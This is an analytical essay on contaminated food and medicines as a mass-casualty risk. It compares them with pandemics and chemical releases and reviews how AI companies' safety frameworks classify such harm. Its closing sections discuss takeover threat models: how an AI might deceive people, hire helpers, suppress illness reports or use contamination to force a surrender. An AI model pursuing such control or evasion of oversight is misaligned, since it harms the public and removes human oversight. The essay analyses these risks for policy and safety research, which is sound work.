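Other shortages have had less clear effects. Raeke (2024) found that during a 2023 shortage of two chemotherapy drugs, prescriptions fell by as much as 15.1%, but deaths among patients with advanced cancer did not rise in the short term. *Drug supply shortages and their perceived consequences for patients* cites a 2019 review in which 10 of 16 studies found that shortages increased deaths. The greatest danger would come from losing a medicine that patients need every day, that has no good substitute and that only a few factories can make.

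The 2018 recall of the blood-pressure drug valsartan is a better test of whether removing a contaminated medicine can do more harm than leaving it on sale. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019) describes 55,461 older Canadians who had received the recalled tablets. Three months later, 10.7%, or about 5,900 people, had not collected a replacement. By the FDA's estimate, the contaminated drug would have caused about seven cancers if all 55,461 had taken the highest dose for another four years. Even a small increase in strokes among the 5,900 could have done more harm than those cancers.

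It doesn't seem to have happened. Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11% to 0.17% in the month after the recall, according to The Hospitalist, but visits for stroke did not suddenly rise. Healio (2020) reports that the researchers could not tell whether the extra patients had lost control of their blood pressure or just wanted new prescriptions.

Americans also coped well when manufacturers recalled valsartan and two similar blood-pressure drugs. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) followed 13.8 million people who had been taking one of the three. Over the next 18 months, they took about as much blood-pressure medicine as before, because many switched to alternatives. Switching increased less among people who paid cash or had one type of public insurance for the poor, so a recall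 of a drug with fewer substitutes might hurt them most.

### Alarms that need no contaminant

In September 2018 an Australian man reportedly swallowed part of a needle hidden in a strawberry. Police soon had more than 230 reports of tampered fruit, involving 68 brands, according to The Canberra Times' *Poor regulation contributed to strawberry contamination crisis, report says*. *Strawberry tampering incident*, a summary by the national food standards agency, FSANZ, explains that the authorities believed only a few were linked to the original incident and most of the rest were hoaxes or copycat acts.

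Nobody died, but growers dumped thousands of tonnes of strawberries. Those they sold fetched about half the usual price, according to Hiscox London Market's *Strawberries and scream*. Police charged a former farm supervisor, but prosecutors dropped the case in 2021.

The Australian Department of Agriculture says that much of the early alarm came from social media and from statements that officials and influencers made before anyone could verify individual reports. The rumours also spread to other products, and Thai media claimed that people had found needles in several kinds of Australian fruit.

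A scare can even make people feel ill. A few weeks after the Belgian government announced the dioxin contamination, schoolchildren across the country complained of nausea and headaches that they blamed on Coca-Cola. Doctors found nothing significant in laboratory tests or examinations, and some researchers suspected that anxiety had caused the symptoms.

AI makes it easier to invent such a scare. One person could produce convincing photographs, a fake laboratory report and hundreds of different accounts of illness in several languages. There is little evidence yet on how much AI would add, and the Australian hoaxers managed without it. Scares may also be limited more by people's attention than by the supply of rumours.

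A false claim that a particular batch contains a particular poison is fairly easy to check, because a laboratory can test the batch. A claim that a medicine will cause disease in 20 years is much harder to disprove, and people who believe it may stop taking the medicine.

Suppose a rumour persuades 5 million of a medicine's 50 million users to stop taking it for a year, and that stopping raises their risk of a stroke or heart attack from 2% to 2.5%. With these invented figures, the rumour would cause 25,000 extra strokes and heart attacks without any contamination. At the same rate, two billion people would have to stop treatment to cause ten million extra strokes and heart attacks. A rumour could therefore plausibly cause a mass-casualty event, but a global catastrophe would need a far larger and longer loss of trust than any of these scares produced.

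False reports could also make a real attack worse. Investigators have to check them, which takes time away from genuine cases, and people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real warning.

### How supplies and trust recover

Most of these markets recovered within months. Belgian poultry production was 53.5% below the previous year's level in June 1999 but 9.1% below by September, and Belgian exports also recovered that autumn. In Germany, valsartan's share of prescriptions for its family of drugs fell by about half after the recalls but stabilised by the summer of 2019, according to *A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall*. Many patients had switched to another drug and stayed on it, so treatment can recover even if use of the original drug does not.

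These recoveries followed problems that affected one country or one type of product. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if several essential products became suspect at once, because people might then distrust the substitutes too.

Trust in the authorities can take longer to return, especially if they seem to have hidden something. Belgium's agriculture ministry first heard about the sick hens on 19 March 1999, and tests confirmed dioxins on 26 April, but the government did not tell the public until 27 May. The government said it had been checking whether the dioxins had reached human food. By then people had been buying contaminated eggs and chicken for weeks. Two ministers resigned, and the ruling party lost the next election.

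Warning the public too soon can also do damage. In 1996, California strawberry growers lost an estimated $16 million in a month after officials wrongly blamed their fruit for an outbreak of Cyclospora. The parasite had come from Guatemalan raspberries.

Officials can reduce both risks by announcing early which products they suspect, how sure they are and what people should use instead. During the valsartan recall, the FDA told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly could be more dangerous than the impurity. Parents looking for formula in 2022, however, had little guidance on which products could replace their usual one. Officials could not tell them where to find formula because nobody was tracking it between the factories and the shops.

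Congress responded later that year with a law requiring formula manufacturers to tell the FDA within five business days about any interruption likely to cut supply significantly. If the FDA expects a shortage, it then has five days to alert the agriculture department, which runs the programme that provides about half of the country's formula.

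## How does the scenario compare with biological and chemical weapons?

A contaminated product harms people only while it keeps reaching them, whereas a contagious disease can spread from patient to patient without a supply chain. A toxic gas reaches people nearby. The table compares a chemical contaminant in a product with a pathogen that spreads from person to person and a toxic chemical released into the air. The ceilings are rough judgements from past events, and a worse event is possible in each column.

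| | Contaminated product | Contagious pathogen | Chemical release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm grows | With the number of new people who use the product | Each case can cause more cases | With the number of people nearby |
| Rough ceiling | Thousands of deaths from one product, or many more if harm appears late | Tens of millions of deaths or more | Thousands of deaths from one release |
| Dependence on continued supply | High | None once it is spreading | Each new group of victims needs a new release |
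| Time to detection | A day to many years | Usually days to weeks, occasionally decades | Minutes to hours |
| Ease of stopping it | Fairly easy once someone identifies the product | Hard, because many people must change their behaviour | It usually ends by itself, but often too soon for anyone to help |
| Quality of the evidence | Good on accidents and fraud, poor on attacks | Good on natural epidemics, very poor on deliberate ones | Fair, from industrial accidents, wars and a few terrorist attacks |

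Contamination resembles a chemical release much more than a pandemic in scale. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, most of them within days. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, but that took armies years of repeated attacks. In 1995 a Japanese cult with trained chemists and its own laboratory released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people.

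An attacker who releases a gas doesn't need to find customers or pass a quality test. But the gas disperses, and people who see others collapsing run away. A contaminated product can reach people across a continent before anyone suspects it, so it could injure more people than a single gas release. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people, far more than any contaminated product or gas release has killed.

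### Why contagion makes such a difference

Suppose 100 people have an infection and the number of infections doubles every five days. If nothing slowed it, the number would double 20 times in 100 days, reaching about 105 million. Contamination that harmed 50 people a day would harm 5,000 in the same time.

Counting infections exaggerates the difference, because infections are usually mild. If 1% of them did serious harm, the outbreak would seriously harm about a million people in 100 days, roughly 200 times as many as the contaminated product. The outbreak would also start more slowly, so for about the first eight weeks the product would have done more harm.

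Stopping sooner therefore matters much more in an epidemic. Stopping both the epidemic and the contaminated product on day 95 instead of day 100 would halve infections but cut the harm from the product by only 5%.

Both calculations leave out a lot. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, and some outbreaks die out by chance. If the doubling time lengthened to 20 days after day 50, there would be about 580,000 infections by day 100, less than 1% of the original total. A steady 50 victims a day is also unrealistic, since batches run out and a recall may end the supply. But a contaminated ingredient can end up in more products, and people may fall ill long after they stop using them.

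Contaminated products can also spread contagious diseases. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, infected blood and blood products gave HIV or hepatitis C to more than 30,000 people in Britain, and about 3,000 of them died. But the HIV epidemic as a whole has killed more than 40 million people, most of whom caught the virus from another person. The epidemic spread for decades before doctors recognised it in 1981.

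HIV also avoided the tradeoff that limits a slow poison, because infected people who felt well unknowingly passed it on. If a contaminated product started an epidemic, removing the product would no longer stop the disease, and the table's pathogen column would describe the scenario better.

### What AI companies count as severe harm

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that explain which dangers they test for and when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold for deaths and injuries matches the definition of a mass-casualty event.

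OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and won't release such a model without strong safeguards. It rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI warns that threats at this level could cause millions of deaths, and gives a biological example. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it uses biological tests as the indicator for both.

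The "High" threshold is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

OpenAI is now replacing the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company believes the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds. The immediate reasons were a new model's hacking ability and a break-in by another model during testing, neither of which involved chemistry.

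OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has a much lower threshold, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. If an AI system had contributed to the syrup poisonings that killed at least 66 children in The Gambia, they would have met this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

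The EU code, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies must also look for other serious risks to public health and safety, so they could add contamination to the list. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also groups chemical and biological weapons with nuclear ones, and includes a test of whether a model would help people with limited resources do severe harm.

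Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher standard, defining "catastrophic risk" as the worst potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another concerns new weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The pandemic's official death toll is about 7 million, far higher than that of any contaminated product. The policy took effect in July 2026 and was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its page about it.

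### Would these rules cover a contaminated product?

None of the danger categories in these frameworks mentions food, pesticides or medicines. Contamination may still fall under one of them, depending on who or what causes it.

The scenario fits the category of chemical weapons best when the poisoning is deliberate. The treaty that bans chemical weapons covers any toxic chemical intended to kill or injure people, however it is delivered, so poisoning a product to cause mass harm counts as a chemical attack. OpenAI's legal framework also refers to the "release, distribution, and use" of dangerous materials, which is broad enough to include putting them in a product. Anthropic's policy would cover the attack only if it could cause catastrophic damage, so the company might handle a plot to kill a few hundred people under its ordinary usage rules.

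If an AI system poisoned people on its own initiative, OpenAI's legal framework would treat the poisoning as loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it. But OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. The levels concern general abilities such as deceiving people and evading monitoring, so a model could reach a high level without knowing anything about factories.

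Accidental contamination is the version of the scenario least like a biological or chemical weapon. A faulty AI system in a factory could easily pass the 50-death threshold without helping anyone build a weapon or escaping anyone's control. OpenAI's legal framework and the EU code mention chemical and biological "accidents", so a company could choose to interpret them broadly. But testing whether a chatbot will explain dangerous chemistry wouldn't reveal that a production system had started to ignore an impurity.

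OpenAI would also have trouble justifying a separate category for contamination under its own criteria. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale and for the same cost with the tools of 2021. The heparin sellers got a contaminant into a widely used medicine more than a decade before that, so AI would have to make contamination much larger or cheaper, or bring it within reach of people who couldn't have done it before. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A fast poison might qualify, but a recall could often prevent much of the damage from a slow one.

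These criteria are reasonable for deciding where an AI company should focus its tests, but less suitable for deciding which dangers matter to the public, because old kinds of disaster can be just as harmful as new ones.

Companies also have protections against misuse besides the frameworks. Anthropic has a separate usage policy that restricts some subjects whatever the user's purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filter was stopping too much legitimate work. It kept the blocks on virology and on toxicology, the subject closest to contamination. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists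 using Claude AI*, 2026). This suggests that monitoring can catch experts as well as novices, though we can't tell from this case how many people it fails to catch.

### Lower priority or neglected?

There is a good case for ranking contamination below engineered pandemics even if contamination is much more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a contamination attack that kills 5,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million. The pandemic's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, twenty times the 5 expected from contamination, although the pandemic is a hundred times less likely.

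AI companies have further reasons to put biology first. Scientific knowledge is probably less useful to a poisoner than to someone making a biological weapon, because the poisoner still needs access to a product. The critic of OpenAI's framework also expects small-scale misuse to be noticed before anything large happens. That would give companies time to restrict the model, unless people have already downloaded it. The argument is more convincing for novices who experiment and fail than for an employee who needs only one piece of advice.

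People who think contamination is neglected can accept all of this, because extra work can do more good on a smaller risk. Suppose $1 million of research would cut the pandemic risk in the example by 0.01%, because many people already work on it, but the contamination risk by 1%. The money would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths a year if spent on pandemics and 0.05 if spent on contamination.

That advantage would shrink quickly as people took up the cheapest and most useful projects. It also depends on the subject being neglected, but contamination in general is not. American food companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year complying with a single rule against deliberate attacks, and drug companies test every batch they sell. Almost nobody, though, has studied how AI changes the danger. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate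 change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but has no separate category for contaminated products. That list is sensible for disasters that could set back civilisation, but it would leave out a danger that could kill thousands.

On balance, contamination deserves much less attention than pandemics, but more than AI researchers give it now, which is almost none. The most useful work would probably focus on people who already have access and on AI systems that run production, because existing tests cover neither. Better independent testing and faster tracing would also reduce ordinary accidents and fraud, so they could be worth paying for even if no AI-assisted attack happened.

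### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the most detailed attempt to compare ways AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0% to 10%, but Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help governments. Axios similarly says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

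The team, made up of an engineer, a mathematician and Vermeer, therefore asked what was possible. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They also ignored any disaster that left enough survivors for humanity to recover.

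They examined three methods, starting with nuclear war. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's existing nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of them, more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.

The second was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not decide whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

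The third was deliberate global heating with industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers called this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would help cause it. Someone would have to make enormous quantities of the gases and hide this from other countries.

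To succeed by any of these methods, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding its actions, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. The team concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be very large. But Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

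Vermeer does not think this justifies stopping AI development, because people would give up its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. Vermeer instead recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, monitoring for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

The team's reasoning applies even more strongly to contaminated products, which it did not study. If a product killed everyone who used it, and 90% of humanity used it, more than 800 million people would survive, about a thousand times as many as after the hypothetical pandemic. The survivors would include most people who live far from the shops and clinics that sold the product.

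The heating scenario is the most similar of the three to contamination, because its chemicals also do harm slowly while the culprit hides. It could threaten everyone because people can't avoid the atmosphere the way they can stop taking a medicine.

The researchers accept that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a society devastated by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Contamination could contribute to a combined attack, although the other methods would probably cause most of the deaths. The study is less reassuring about smaller disasters than it may seem, because it considered only extinction. A contaminated product that killed a million people would not have counted against its hypothesis.

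### If an AI were already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about threats to human survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The organisation argues that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that researchers can't predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are.

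Its main objection is that gaining power over people seldom requires killing them all. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI might also gain control by manipulating what people believe, or by stealing money and using it to hire them. It could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

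One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that the Observatory should have described a method RAND had missed. The first point is fair, but the second misses the Observatory's argument that control makes the choice of method unimportant. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls such incidents "increasingly plausible" and recommends planning for them, so RAND and the Observatory disagree mainly about what a study of extinction should measure.

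Contamination could kill far more people after an AI had taken control of a country than it could today. All the protections for food and medicines depend on people who are free to raise the alarm and act on it, and an AI in control could order laboratories to pass bad batches, suppress reports of illness and forbid recalls.

But almost any other method would be easier too, such as stopping food deliveries. Guarding against contamination in particular would achieve little at that stage, and the effort would be better spent on preventing the loss of control. If the Observatory is right, an AI system's ability to evade oversight, obtain money and recruit people is a more important warning sign than its knowledge of poisons.

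An AI might instead use contamination to gain control. If the Rotterdam proportion applied everywhere, killing about 43,000 people might be enough to make the United States surrender, and killing about a million might be enough for the whole world. Both tolls are far short of extinction, but far above that of any known case of contamination.

There is no reason to expect that proportion to hold. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb another city. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, roughly 0.09% of the population and seven times the Dutch proportion, yet Britain kept fighting. The number of deaths matters less than whether people believe that an enemy can keep killing them and that they can't prevent it.

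A poisoner would find that hard to establish. To make demands, it would have to reveal that the deaths were deliberate, and people would then test their food, change brands and look for the source. The poisoner would lose the concealment that makes contamination dangerous. An AI that only wanted to distract a government while it did something else might have more success, but the Australian strawberry scare showed that causing such a distraction takes almost no contamination.
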